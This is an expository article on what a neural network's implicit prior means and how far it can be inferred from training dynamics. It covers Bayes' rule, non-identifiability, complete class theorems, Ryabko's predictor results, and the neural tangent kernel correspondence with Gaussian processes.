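# Inferring a neural network's implicit prior from its training dynamics

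## What does it mean to say that a neural network has a prior?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. A hypothesis here is a candidate account of how the data arise, usually a function that the network could compute. A neural network's implicit prior is a weighting of hypotheses that nobody wrote down but that would account for the solutions the network reaches in training. Engineers choose the network's architecture, training data and training procedure, and these choices favour some functions over others. Researchers try to infer the favoured functions from the course of training because a finished network's outputs alone are not enough to identify them.

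### Weights, loss and functions

A neural network computes a function using many small units, or neurons, each of which applies a simple rule to a weighted sum of its inputs. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) at first sets that structure aside and writes the network as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the list of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, engineers draw the weights at random from a simple distribution (the initialisation), and an algorithm then adjusts them until the function is close to the desired one on the training data.

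The adjustment relies on a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired outputs. Gradient descent finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights a small step the other way:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant, estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

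The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with them. Usually many settings give the same function. For example, in the toy network $f(x) = abx$, suppose the weights $a$ and $b$ can each be 0 or 1. Three of the four settings give the zero function and one gives $f(x) = x$, so picking weights uniformly at random makes the zero function three times as likely as $f(x) = x$.

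### Two functions that fit the same data

Suppose the training data are the two points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The functions $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = x^4$ both fit them perfectly, but at input 2 the first gives 2 and the second gives 16. Training loss can't distinguish the two functions, so if a learner regularly ends at one of them, the cause must be something other than fit, which is called the learner's inductive bias.

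A model small enough to solve by hand shows where such a bias can come from. Let $f(x) = ax + bx^4$, with weights $a$ and $b$. Every setting with $a + b = 1$ fits both points. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that in models that are linear in their weights, like this one, gradient descent with small steps ends at the solution nearest its starting point. Starting from zero, it ends at $a = b = 1/2$, and the trained model outputs 9 at input 2. If we rescale the second weight, so that $f(x) = ax + 10bx^4$, the model can still express exactly the same functions and the data are unchanged, but the solution nearest zero is now about 1% $x$ and 99% $x^4$, and the output at 2 is about 15.9.

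Real networks show the same underdetermination on a larger scale. In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) fitted a network with about 4,000 weights to five data points. All five runs produced a smooth curve through the points. When Mingard added deliberately awkward points, the same network fitted a far more jagged curve, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the smoothness. The theorems showing that networks can approximate any function do not explain it either, since histograms can also approximate any function (*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, 2026).

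Knowing the bias would help predict what a network does on inputs its training data do not cover. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, gives this as the reason the question matters for AI alignment. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares the situation with early steam engines, which engineers needed a science to make safe. Prediction is a more modest aim than explaining why networks succeed. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes that an appeal to simplicity explains success only if we also assume that simpler solutions are better. Prediction does not require that assumption, because knowing the bias is equally useful whether it is good or bad.

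### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior, the weight each hypothesis has once the data are in:

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

Here $P(f)$ is the prior weight of function $f$, $P(S \mid f)$ is the probability of the training data $S$ if $f$ is true, and $P(S)$ is the total probability of the data over all hypotheses.

Suppose a learner considers three functions, with prior weights of 60% for $x$, 15% for $x^4$ and 25% for $1-x$. The two data points have no noise, so their probability under each function is 1 if the function fits them and 0 if it doesn't. Only $x$ and $x^4$ fit, so the total probability of the data is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. Dividing the prior weights of $x$ and $x^4$ by this total gives posterior weights of 80% and 20%. The average prediction at input 2, using these weights, is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 16 = 4.8.

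The odds between $x$ and $x^4$ are still four to one after the data, and they will stay there until one of the two functions fails to fit a new data point. So the prior alone determines the ranking of functions that fit noiseless data perfectly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* uses Wilson and Izmailov's distinction between a model's support, which is the set of functions that get any prior weight, and its inductive bias, which is how the prior divides its weight among them.

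### Three meanings of "the network's prior"

A neural network's prior is implicit, since nobody gives the network an explicit set of probabilities. Writers use the term "prior" in one of three senses, and they do not always say which.

**The initialisation prior** is the distribution over functions that results from drawing weights at random and recording which function each draw computes. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, take the prior weight of a function to be the chance that a random draw computes it:

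$$P(f) = \Pr_{\theta \sim p}\left[f_\theta = f\right].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the random weights, and $f_\theta$ is the function that the parameter-function map assigns to the weights $\theta$. If we discard every draw that fails to fit the training data, the remaining draws follow the Bayesian posterior for this prior. Neither the prior nor the posterior involves gradient descent. The prior is measured before training and serves as a baseline for what training does later.

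**The loss-geometry preference** comes from the shape of the loss around each solution. Many weight settings give the same function, so solutions often lie in valleys along which the weights can move without changing the loss. In Skalse's example of a network with ten weights, a solution on a one-dimensional valley has in effect nine dimensions, and a solution where two such valleys cross has eight. Loosely, a solution with fewer effective dimensions has more nearly-as-good settings around it, and a Bayesian learner with enough data puts most of its probability there. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory makes this precise. Classical theory assumes that different weights always give different models, as Daniel Murfet explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), but neural networks break that assumption. "Prior" is a loose word for this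 preference, since the loss depends on the data.

**The effective prior** is the prior that would make the results of actual training look Bayesian. Mingard and colleagues define $P_{\text{OPT}}(f \mid S)$ as the probability that a given optimiser, started from random weights, ends at $f$ after fitting $S$. One can then look for a single prior that reproduces these probabilities for every training set, but there may be none. If training on one data set produced $x$ four times as often as $x^4$, and training on a larger noiseless set that both functions still fit produced them equally often, no fixed prior could match both results.

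Mingard's thesis therefore approximates the prior, starting with a list of images from two classes and giving the first image a random label. A new network trains on that example until it makes no error, and its prediction for the second image becomes that image's label. Another new network trains on both images to label the third, and so on. The full list of labels is one sample, and repeating the procedure many times gives a distribution. This would recover the true prior if the learner were exactly Bayesian and the data noiseless, but for SGD it gives only an estimate. On 20 or 100 images of handwritten digits, higher learning rates concentrated the estimated prior on fewer functions. The rankings of functions under different optimisers and learning rates correlated strongly, though not perfectly. Mingard warns that some of the concentration may be a by-product of very large steps.

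The model $f(x) = ax + 10bx^4$, which can be solved by hand, shows how these notions can differ. If $a$ and $b$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution and then trained by gradient descent with tiny steps, the distribution of end points matches the Bayesian posterior exactly, so the initialisation prior and the effective prior agree. The loss geometry gives no reason to prefer one solution over another, because the loss has the same curvature at every solution. With a slight weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero, every run ends at practically the same function given long enough, wherever it began, so the effective prior no longer agrees with the initialisation prior.

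Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found something similar in working image classifiers. They trained ResNet-9, a small network, on CIFAR-10 photographs and varied the scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, the network fitted over 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the gap. Under Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was 4.3 points. A well-tuned SGD recipe with larger steps and weight decay closed the gap and reached 94.2% accuracy.

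These networks rescale the signals in each layer, which should largely cancel a change in the scale of the weights. The initialisation prior over functions was therefore probably much the same at every scale, and the gap of about 26 points arose during training. If that is right, even a perfect measurement of the initialisation prior would not have predicted the results of low-rate SGD. But the experiment varied only the scale, and a training recipe that removes the effect of scale may not remove other effects of the starting weights.

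Evidence about one of these quantities does not necessarily apply to the others. Counting the functions that random weights produce gives evidence about the initialisation prior, and estimating how flat the loss is around a solution gives evidence about the loss-geometry preference. Learning about the effective prior requires repeated training runs.

### What counts as training dynamics

Training dynamics are the record of a network's weights, outputs and loss geometry during training. The weight updates are the most direct part of that record. If an optimiser followed only the loss, each update would equal the gradient step, so a consistent difference between the two points to another influence. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fits that difference with a regulariser, a penalty on certain weight settings. A regulariser can be equivalent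 to a prior. For example, minimising a squared-error loss plus a penalty on squared weights finds the peak of a Bayesian posterior whose prior on the weights is a bell curve.

The order in which a network learns patterns is another part of its prior. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited images so that their simplest statistics, such as average pixel values, matched those of a different class. Early in training, networks assigned the edited images to that other class, but later they stopped. Researchers can also save copies of the weights at intervals (checkpoints) and measure the loss geometry around each one.

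Retraining on other data also belongs on the list, because one run often provides too little information. In a linear model with ten weights, Rudoler and colleagues wanted to recover a penalty with 55 unknown numbers. A single trained model gave them only ten equations, but training the same model on ten data sets gave them enough to recover the whole penalty.

### The search since 2014

The modern form of the question dates from Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of neurons, at increasing widths. On handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training set perfectly. Test error kept falling as they added more units, although by the textbook account this should have led to overfitting, meaning a good fit to the training data and poor results on new data. In experiments on smaller training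 sets, it kept falling even with 5% of the labels randomised. They had added no regulariser, and they held that most solutions that perfectly fit a large network's training data would generalise terribly. They concluded that something other than network size was restraining the network, and suggested that the optimiser tended to find solutions with small weights.

Many researchers then looked for the bias in the optimiser, but Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis looked for it in the architecture. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), they reported that two variants of SGD found particular functions about as often as random sampling of weights that fit the training data perfectly. Mingard and colleagues extended the comparison to standard image and text data and called the optimiser's contribution a second-order effect.

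*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) studies a learner with no optimiser, which picks weights uniformly at random from all settings within a fixed range that fit the data. Madhow and Wang proved that if a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can express the true function, a random perfect fit to $n$ examples by a large network of width $W$ and depth $D$ has an error rate of order $wdWD/n$, up to logarithmic factors. This is because so many of the large network's weight settings nearly reproduce the small network that they outweigh the settings that fit the data but generalise poorly.

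Under those conditions, the pessimism of 2014 about typical solutions is wrong, at least if we count solutions by volume. But the conditions are demanding. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the bound is not very informative until $n$ is well above 300,000. That is still far below the large network's roughly nine million weights. The theorem shows that good generalisation does not require a clever optimiser, but it does not establish how closely gradient descent resembles a random draw.

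## Why do a trained network's outputs not settle what its prior is?

Suppose a trained network behaves as if it gave hypothesis A odds of 8 to 1 over hypothesis B. Those odds reflect the combined effect of the prior and the training data, so the outputs alone don't show whether the prior favored A.

### Prior and evidence trade off

For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule reduces to a multiplication, which Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, present in terms of odds:

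$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(S \mid B)}.$$

The last ratio is the Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are under A than under B. Posterior odds of 8 to 1 can come from prior odds of 8 to 1 and data equally probable under both hypotheses, or from even prior odds and data eight times as probable under A.

The statistician Philip Dawid gave a definition in 1979 that fits this case. Take a model with two unknowns, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and data $y$. Then $\theta_2$ is non-identifiable if the data add nothing to what $\theta_1$ already tells us about it:

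$$p(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1, y) = p(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1).$$

A parameter $\theta_2$ is non-identifiable exactly when the probability of the data, given $\theta_1$, does not depend on $\theta_2$. Here, the researcher's data are the network's outputs, $\theta_1$ is the network's posterior odds, and $\theta_2$ is its prior odds. The outputs depend only on the posterior odds, so the prior odds are non-identifiable.

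As Sosa and colleagues point out, a researcher's beliefs about a non-identifiable quantity can still change. Suppose a network's outputs give odds of 8 to 1, which is three doublings from even. If the researcher assumed in advance that the prior odds and the Bayes factor vary independently around even, following equally wide bell curves when measured in doublings, the best guess is that each contributed 1.5 doublings. That makes the prior odds about 2.8 to 1. If the researcher instead assumed that the prior odds have a quarter of the Bayes factor's variance, the best guess for the prior odds is 0.6 doublings, or about 1.5 to 1. The outputs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the researcher's assumptions.

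The Bayes factor can also depend on a prior within a hypothesis. Sosa and colleagues consider a city with 49,581 newborn boys and 48,870 newborn girls. They compare the hypothesis that boys make up exactly half of births with an alternative that treats every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The data favour "exactly half" by about 19 to 1. But if the alternative covers only proportions from 49% to 51%, the same data favour it by about 2.6 to 1. The claim that a network is biased towards simple functions also covers a whole family of hypotheses, so the evidence for it depends on how we spread the weight within that family.

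### Different hypotheses, same predictions

So far we have assumed that we know which hypotheses the learner is considering. Predictions do not settle that either. Imagine a learner that has seen $h$ heads in $n$ coin flips and gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

Ryabko (2009) notes in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* that Laplace's rule follows from a uniform prior over a coin's possible biases. On this reading, the learner considers infinitely many hypotheses and gradually finds out which one is right.

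The same rule describes a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". At each step someone draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another ball of the same kind. After $n$ draws with $h$ heads, $h+1$ of the $n+2$ balls are marked "heads". A learner who is certain that this urn produces the sequence makes the same predictions as Laplace's learner. For example, both give heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. But the second learner has only one hypothesis and gives it a probability of 100% both before and after seeing the data.

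*Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1997) adds a third description, in which each hypothesis specifies the result of every flip. For the first three flips, the prior gives 1/4 each to all heads and all tails, and 1/12 to each of the other six sequences. Learning means ruling out the sequences that don't match the flips seen so far, and the predictions are the same as in the other two descriptions.

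Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky choose between descriptions that make the same predictions by imposing two requirements. First, each hypothesis should capture a pattern, so that someone who knows it does not need the past to forecast the distant future. Second, the hypotheses should be learnable, so that a long-term observer ends up predicting as well as someone who was told the right one. The urn fails the first requirement because an early run of heads affects all later draws. The complete sequences fail the second because past flips never reveal future ones. The coin biases meet both. *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1999) proves that a description meeting both requirements exists and is essentially unique if, roughly, new observations eventually stop mattering much for the distant future. But the requirements express what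 we want from a description, and the learner need not work that way internally.

If we insist that every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias, the predictions do determine the prior. More generally, *Some developments of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya sequences* (2025) notes that the prior is in principle recoverable from the predictions when the sequence is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability. We can see how this works for Laplace's rule, which gives $k$ heads in a row a probability of

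$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \cdots \times \frac{k}{k+1} = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Under a prior over the bias $\theta$, this probability is the average of $\theta^k$. Only the uniform prior gives the right average for every $k$.

But we need every $k$. Consider a prior that gives equal weight to two coins, with biases of 21.1% and 78.9%, and allows no others. Its predictions for the first three flips match Laplace's rule to within rounding, whatever comes up. They first differ at the fourth flip. After three heads, the two-coin prior gives a 77.8% probability of another head, while Laplace's rule gives 80%. A short record of predictions therefore can't distinguish a prior over two hypotheses from one over infinitely many.

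Recovering a prior this way is even harder for neural networks. We would need to know what the network predicts after training on many different datasets, and its predictions would have to be independent of the order of the training examples, which is usually not quite true with SGD.

### One trained network shows one function

Suppose there are ten possible inputs and each gets one of two labels, which allows $2^{10}$ = 1,024 functions. If we train a network until it fits six labelled inputs, 16 functions remain possible. The trained network computes one of them, but a prior over all 1,024 functions has 1,023 independent probabilities.

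What we learn about the prior weights depends on how training selects a function. If the trained network's function is a random draw from the posterior, any prior that gave that function nonzero weight could have produced it. If training always ends at the function with the most posterior weight, we also learn that none of the other 15 functions that fit the data had more prior weight. But the selected function could have had nearly all the prior weight or only slightly more than another function. In either case, we learn nothing about the 1,008 functions that the data ruled out.

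Networks that output probabilities have the same problem. If a network assigns a label a probability of 80%, it may be averaging over several hypotheses, with 80% of the weight on those that predict that label, or it may be putting all its weight on a single hypothesis in which the label is random and comes up 80% of the time.

### Why "some prior fits" is a weak claim

A general theorem showing that any good learner must be Bayesian might get around these difficulties. The best-known result of this kind is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which compares procedures for making decisions from data by their expected losses in each possible state of the world. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure does at least as well in every state and better in some state. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives the simplest version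 of the theorem, which says that if there are finitely many states and the losses are finite, every admissible procedure is the best choice under some prior.

A procedure that is Bayesian in Wald's sense is the best choice under some prior, but it may be the best choice under a wide range of priors. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and three procedures. A cautious procedure loses 1 in either state. A second loses 0 in A and 4 in B, and a third does the reverse. If the prior probability of A is $\pi$, the average losses are 1, $4(1-\pi)$ and $4\pi$, so the cautious procedure is the best choice for any $\pi$ between 25% and 75%. If a learner uses it, its prior could make A anywhere from a third as likely as B to three times as likely. Finding even this range required knowing the losses. For an agent, different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choices, just as different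 combinations of prior odds and evidence can lead to the same posterior odds.

Duanmu and Roy explain that the theorem's link between admissible and Bayesian procedures fails even when the unknown state is a list of real numbers. It holds again if the space of states is compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges) and strong regularity conditions are met. Without these conditions, an admissible procedure may only be a limit of Bayesian ones, or may need an "improper" prior whose total weight is infinite.

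Admissibility is a demanding condition. Sosa and colleagues describe a statistician who estimates three or more unknown means from one noisy measurement of each. Reporting the measurements unchanged is the obvious procedure, but it is inadmissible because the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks them all toward zero by an amount that depends on the data, has a lower expected squared error whatever the true means are. Since such a natural procedure can be inadmissible, we can't assume that a trained network is admissible.

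Daniil Ryabko's theorem concerns learners that predict a sequence one symbol at a time, which is closer to what language models do. It covers any class of processes that might generate the sequence, provided the symbols come from a finite alphabet. If some predictor's average error vanishes in the long run on every process in the class, then some Bayesian predictor achieves the same, with a prior that gives weight to only a countable list of processes from the class. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) extended the result to classes on which no predictor's error vanishes. *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (Ryabko, 2018) showed that for any predictor there is a Bayesian one whose total loss after $n$ symbols is higher by at most about $8 \log n$, plus smaller terms. After a million symbols, the main term is about 159 bits.

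This result shows that the Bayesian predictor matches the original predictor's loss, but the two may still make different predictions along the way. Ryabko also constructs the prior from the original predictor, so the prior's existence does not show that the original predictor relied on it.

We can infer little about a learner's prior from its good performance. Suppose two learners predict flips of a coin with unknown bias. One has a uniform prior over all biases, and the other gives positive weight to every bias that is a fraction, such as 7/10, and only to those. These priors have essentially nothing in common, because the fractions have a total weight of zero under the uniform prior. Ryabko shows that the second learner still predicts every coin well in the long run. For example, suppose the true bias is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.7071, and the learner's prior gives 7/10 a weight of one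 in a thousand. The low weight adds at most about 10 bits to the total loss, and the slightly wrong bias adds about 0.00017 bits per flip. After 10,000 flips, the average excess loss is at most about 0.0012 bits per flip. With more data, fractions closer to the true bias come to dominate the learner's predictions.

Ryabko's positive results above all assume the realisable case, in which the process generating the data belongs to the class. In *Things Bayes can't do*, Ryabko (2016) found that the conclusion can fail without this assumption. The goal is then to predict nearly as well as the best predictor in a given class, whatever the data. Ryabko constructed a class for which some predictor's average shortfall relative to the best in the class vanishes over time, while every Bayesian predictor with a prior on that class falls short by a fixed amount per symbol.

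The construction starts with a coin that lands heads a third of the time. For each typical sequence of flips, the class contains one specialist, which predicts with the coin's probabilities until the data depart from its sequence and then predicts the symbol 2 forever. On its own sequence, a specialist loses about 0.92 bits per flip, the same as a predictor that always uses the coin's probabilities. A Bayesian predictor must also infer which of the uncountably many specialists to follow, which adds on average at least another 0.92 bits of loss per flip. The predictor that always uses the coin's probabilities avoids this extra loss, but it is not in the class.

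However, the successful predictor in this example is an average of three components from outside the class, so it is Bayesian if we allow other hypotheses. Any predictor that gives a probability for each next symbol after every possible history is trivially Bayesian, because we can treat the whole predictor as a single hypothesis with a weight of 100%, as with the Pólya urn. The claim that some prior fits therefore rules out nothing unless we fix the hypotheses in advance, in which case it can be false. The case with fixed hypotheses seems more relevant to networks trained on human text or photographs, because no setting of a network's weights is likely to reproduce exactly the process that generated the data.

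### What further observations add

We can easily find a Bayesian learner's prior odds from its posterior odds if we know the likelihoods it uses. Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 40%. Each head is twice as probable under A, so three heads give a Bayes factor of 8. If a learner using these probabilities reaches odds of 8 to 1 for A after three heads, its prior odds were even. If it reaches 24 to 1, they were 3 to 1. We can then check the answer on other data. A learner with even prior odds should reach 2 × 2 × 1/3, or 4 to 3, after two heads and a tail.

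The calculation works because we know the likelihood, the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data. For a network, we usually don't. Suppose the loss is squared error, and two functions have total squared errors of 2 and 4 on the training data. If we treat the errors as Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, the first function's likelihood is about 2.7 times the second's. With a variance of 1/4, it is about 55 times the second's. We can't work out which variance to use from training, because reducing it from 1 to 1/4 multiplies the loss by four, and if we also divide the learning rate by four, gradient descent takes exactly the same steps.

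Classifiers usually train on a loss that does define a probability for each label. But training typically goes through every example many times and stops when the engineers decide, so it is unclear how much evidence each example should count for. This doesn't matter when comparing functions that fit noiseless labels perfectly, because the data leave the odds between them unchanged, as with $x$ and $x^4$ earlier. This is one reason many experiments on implicit priors use networks trained to zero error.

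Retraining on other data sets gives us more equations, but it can also add unknowns. With $k$ data sets, we observe $k$ posterior odds, while the unknowns are $k$ Bayes factors and the prior odds. There is always one more unknown than there are equations, unless some assumption relates the Bayes factors to each other. A regulariser fitted to a single trained model may not be unique for a similar reason.

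Suppose the learner counts each flip as some fixed fraction of a full observation. Its odds are 8 to 1 after three heads and 16 to 1 after six. The last three heads doubled the odds, whereas full observations would have multiplied them by eight. Each flip therefore counts as a third of an observation, and the prior odds were 4 to 1. A third data set could test whether the fraction stays fixed.

Retraining a network to a perfect fit on noiseless data can also test whether a single prior exists. If repeated runs produce $f$ twice as often as $g$ on one data set, and $g$ three times as often as $h$ on another, then under a fixed prior they must produce $f$ six times as often as $h$ on any data set that $f$ and $h$ both fit.

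How a learner's predictions change during training can distinguish priors that lead to the same final answer. Adapting an example from Ryabko, suppose each hypothesis is a sequence of $k$ zeros followed by ones forever, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ If the prior weights are proportional to $1/k^2$, a learner that has seen 100 zeros assigns about 99% probability to another zero. If the weights are $2^{-k}$, it assigns 50%, however many zeros it has seen. Once a one appears, both learners put all their weight on the correct hypothesis and predict identically, so only their earlier predictions show which prior each had.

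In this example, each step brings one new piece of evidence. A training step in a network may instead reuse old examples, and its effect depends on the learning rate. A network may also learn a pattern early because the pattern is common in the data, even if the network's prior does not especially favor it. To tell whether the data or the prior explains the early learning, researchers can change how common the pattern is and train again.

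Networks with identical outputs can differ in their **loss geometry**. Suppose the weights of the toy network $f(x) = abx$ can now be any real numbers, and the correct function is zero. At $x = 1$ the squared error is $(ab)^2$. The settings $a = 0, b = 1$ and $a = b = 0$ both give the zero function. At the first setting, raising $a$ by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.01. At the second, raising both weights by 0.1 raises it only to 0.0001. So the second setting has more settings near it with almost zero loss, a difference that can't be inferred from the outputs.

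To turn this into a prior, we also need a distribution over the weights. Suppose we replace $a$ with $c^3$, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. If we draw $a$ uniformly between −1 and 1, it falls within 0.001 of zero 0.1% of the time. If we draw $c$ uniformly from the same range, $c^3$ falls that close to zero 10% of the time.

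## When can the prior be recovered exactly from training?

Exact recovery is possible when a model is linear in its weights. The model then learns each pattern in the data at a speed proportional to the variance that a Gaussian prior gives the pattern. Very wide neural networks come close to this case, although learning speed and prior variance don't fully match even at infinite width. For ordinary networks, researchers can fit a penalty to the weight updates, but turning the penalty into a prior over functions takes further steps.

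### Learning speeds and prior variances

One example is the model $f(x) = (a + 0.1\,bx)/\sqrt{2}$, where $a$ sets the line's level and $b$ its slope. The training data are the points (−1, 0) and (1, 2), which lie on the line $1 + x$. Gradient descent starts from $a = b = 0$ and takes very small steps on half the total squared error. The training time $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate.

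Each weight changes at a rate that depends on the remaining errors and on how sensitive the outputs are to that weight. If $r_j = y_j - f(x_j)$ is the error on example $j$, the chain rule gives the rate of change of the output at any input $x$:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \sum_j K(x, x_j)\, r_j, \qquad K(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_k}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_k}.$$

The function $K$, called a kernel, measures how much a small training step on $x'$ moves the output at $x$. In a linear model the sensitivities do not depend on the weights, so $K$ stays the same throughout training. Here $K$ equals 0.505 for either training input paired with itself and 0.495 for the two inputs paired with each other.

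The errors therefore follow $dr/dt = -Kr$. An eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors that $K$ only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. In this example, equal errors on both points have an eigenvalue of 1, and equal and opposite errors have an eigenvalue of 0.01. Along each eigenvector, the error $e_i$ shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so

$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\, e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

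At $t = 1$ the model has fitted 63% ($1 - e^{-1}$) of the level and 1% of the slope, so its line is about $0.63 + 0.01x$.

Now consider a Bayesian learner that draws $a$ and $b$ from independent standard normal distributions. The resulting prior over functions is a Gaussian process, which means that the outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ works out to exactly $K(x,x')$, so the prior variance along eigenvector $i$ is $\lambda_i$. If the learner expects the labels to contain normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, its average prediction fits a fraction

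$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \sigma^2}$$

of that component. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, it fits 50% of the level and 1% of the slope.

The same $\lambda_i$ appears in both formulas, so we can read the prior from the learning speeds. At $t = 1$ the error in the level has fallen to 36.8% of its starting value and the error in the slope to 99.0%. The negative logarithms of these fractions are 1 and 0.01, so the prior variance of the level is 100 times that of the slope, which means the prior favours nearly flat lines.

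If we don't know the learning rate, we can recover only this ratio, because doubling the learning rate doubles both speeds. The missing scale doesn't affect the average prediction from noiseless data, but it affects how uncertain the learner is about new inputs. With noisy data, it also affects how closely the learner fits the labels.

The two learners end with the same average prediction if gradient descent runs to convergence and the Bayesian learner's noise variance $\sigma^2$ is zero. Before convergence, the match is approximate. Setting $\sigma^2 = 1/t$ makes the fractions of each pattern they have fitted nearly equal when they have barely begun to learn it. The gap is largest when $\lambda_i t$ is about 2.5, where gradient descent has fitted 92% of the pattern and the Bayesian learner 72%.

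*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) points out that no choice of $\sigma^2$ for each $t$ makes the fractions equal for every eigenvalue. It compares continuous-time gradient descent with ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of squared coefficients. With penalty strength $1/t$, the expected squared error of gradient descent in estimating the coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

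When both methods use their best settings, gradient descent with early stopping has at least as much error as ridge regression, but at most 22% more, averaged over the true coefficients. If the coefficients and noise are normally distributed, the best ridge estimate is also the exact Bayesian one, so gradient descent stopped at the best moment is not quite Bayesian. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (2013) proves that the two methods have the same type of error bounds for a broad range of kernels.

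### Very wide networks

The kernel formula also applies to neural networks, whose kernel Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the neural tangent kernel. A network's sensitivities depend on its current weights, so the kernel usually changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers if the connections are scaled by one over the square root of the width. The limiting kernel depends only on the architecture and the variances of the starting weights. The errors then decay exponentially along fixed eigenvectors, as in the linear model.

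This happens because a wide network can change its output by moving each hidden unit very little. In a layer of $n$ units, each needs to move by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is too little to change the sensitivities noticeably. Researchers call this lazy training. But *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) found that the layer as a whole still moves. Each unit's squared movement is about $1/n$, so the sum over all $n$ units does not vanish as the network grows.

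Lee, Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly real networks approach the infinite-width limit in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019). They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the kernel was almost inversely proportional to the width. Linear approximations also predicted the training of larger networks well, including a wide residual network, a common design for classifying images.

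For an infinitely wide network trained to convergence on squared error, the average prediction over random starts is

$$\mu(x) = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\, Y,$$

where $\Theta$ is the tangent kernel, $X$ the training inputs and $Y$ the labels. This is exactly the average prediction of a Gaussian process with covariance $\Theta$ and noiseless data. If the average prediction is all we care about, the tangent kernel gives us the prior.

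But the spread of predictions across random starts does not match. We can see why in a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The formulas of Jacot and colleagues give a correlation of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, between the untrained network's outputs at two perpendicular inputs of the same length, A and B. If we learn that the output at A should be one unit higher, Bayesian updating of the initialisation prior raises the expected output at B by about 0.32.

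Gradient descent raises it by only 0.16. Half of the change at A comes from the last layer, which also changes the output at B. The other half comes from the hidden layer, whose weights move in the direction of A, and this movement doesn't affect the output at B.

No other prior can fix this. With no training data, a Bayesian learner's posterior is its prior, so the prior must match the distribution of the untrained network's outputs, which is the initialisation prior. That prior gives the wrong prediction after a single training example. Lee and colleagues state that gradient descent in this setting does not produce samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

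The match is exact if we train only the last layer, because the tangent kernel is then the same as the covariance of the initial outputs. It is also exact for networks with no nonlinearity and no bias terms, where the two kernels are proportional. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) made the match exact while training every layer by adding a fixed random function to the network's output, which supplies the variance that the initial outputs lack. In the infinite-width limit, each trained network is then an exact sample from the posterior of a Gaussian process with covariance $\Theta$.

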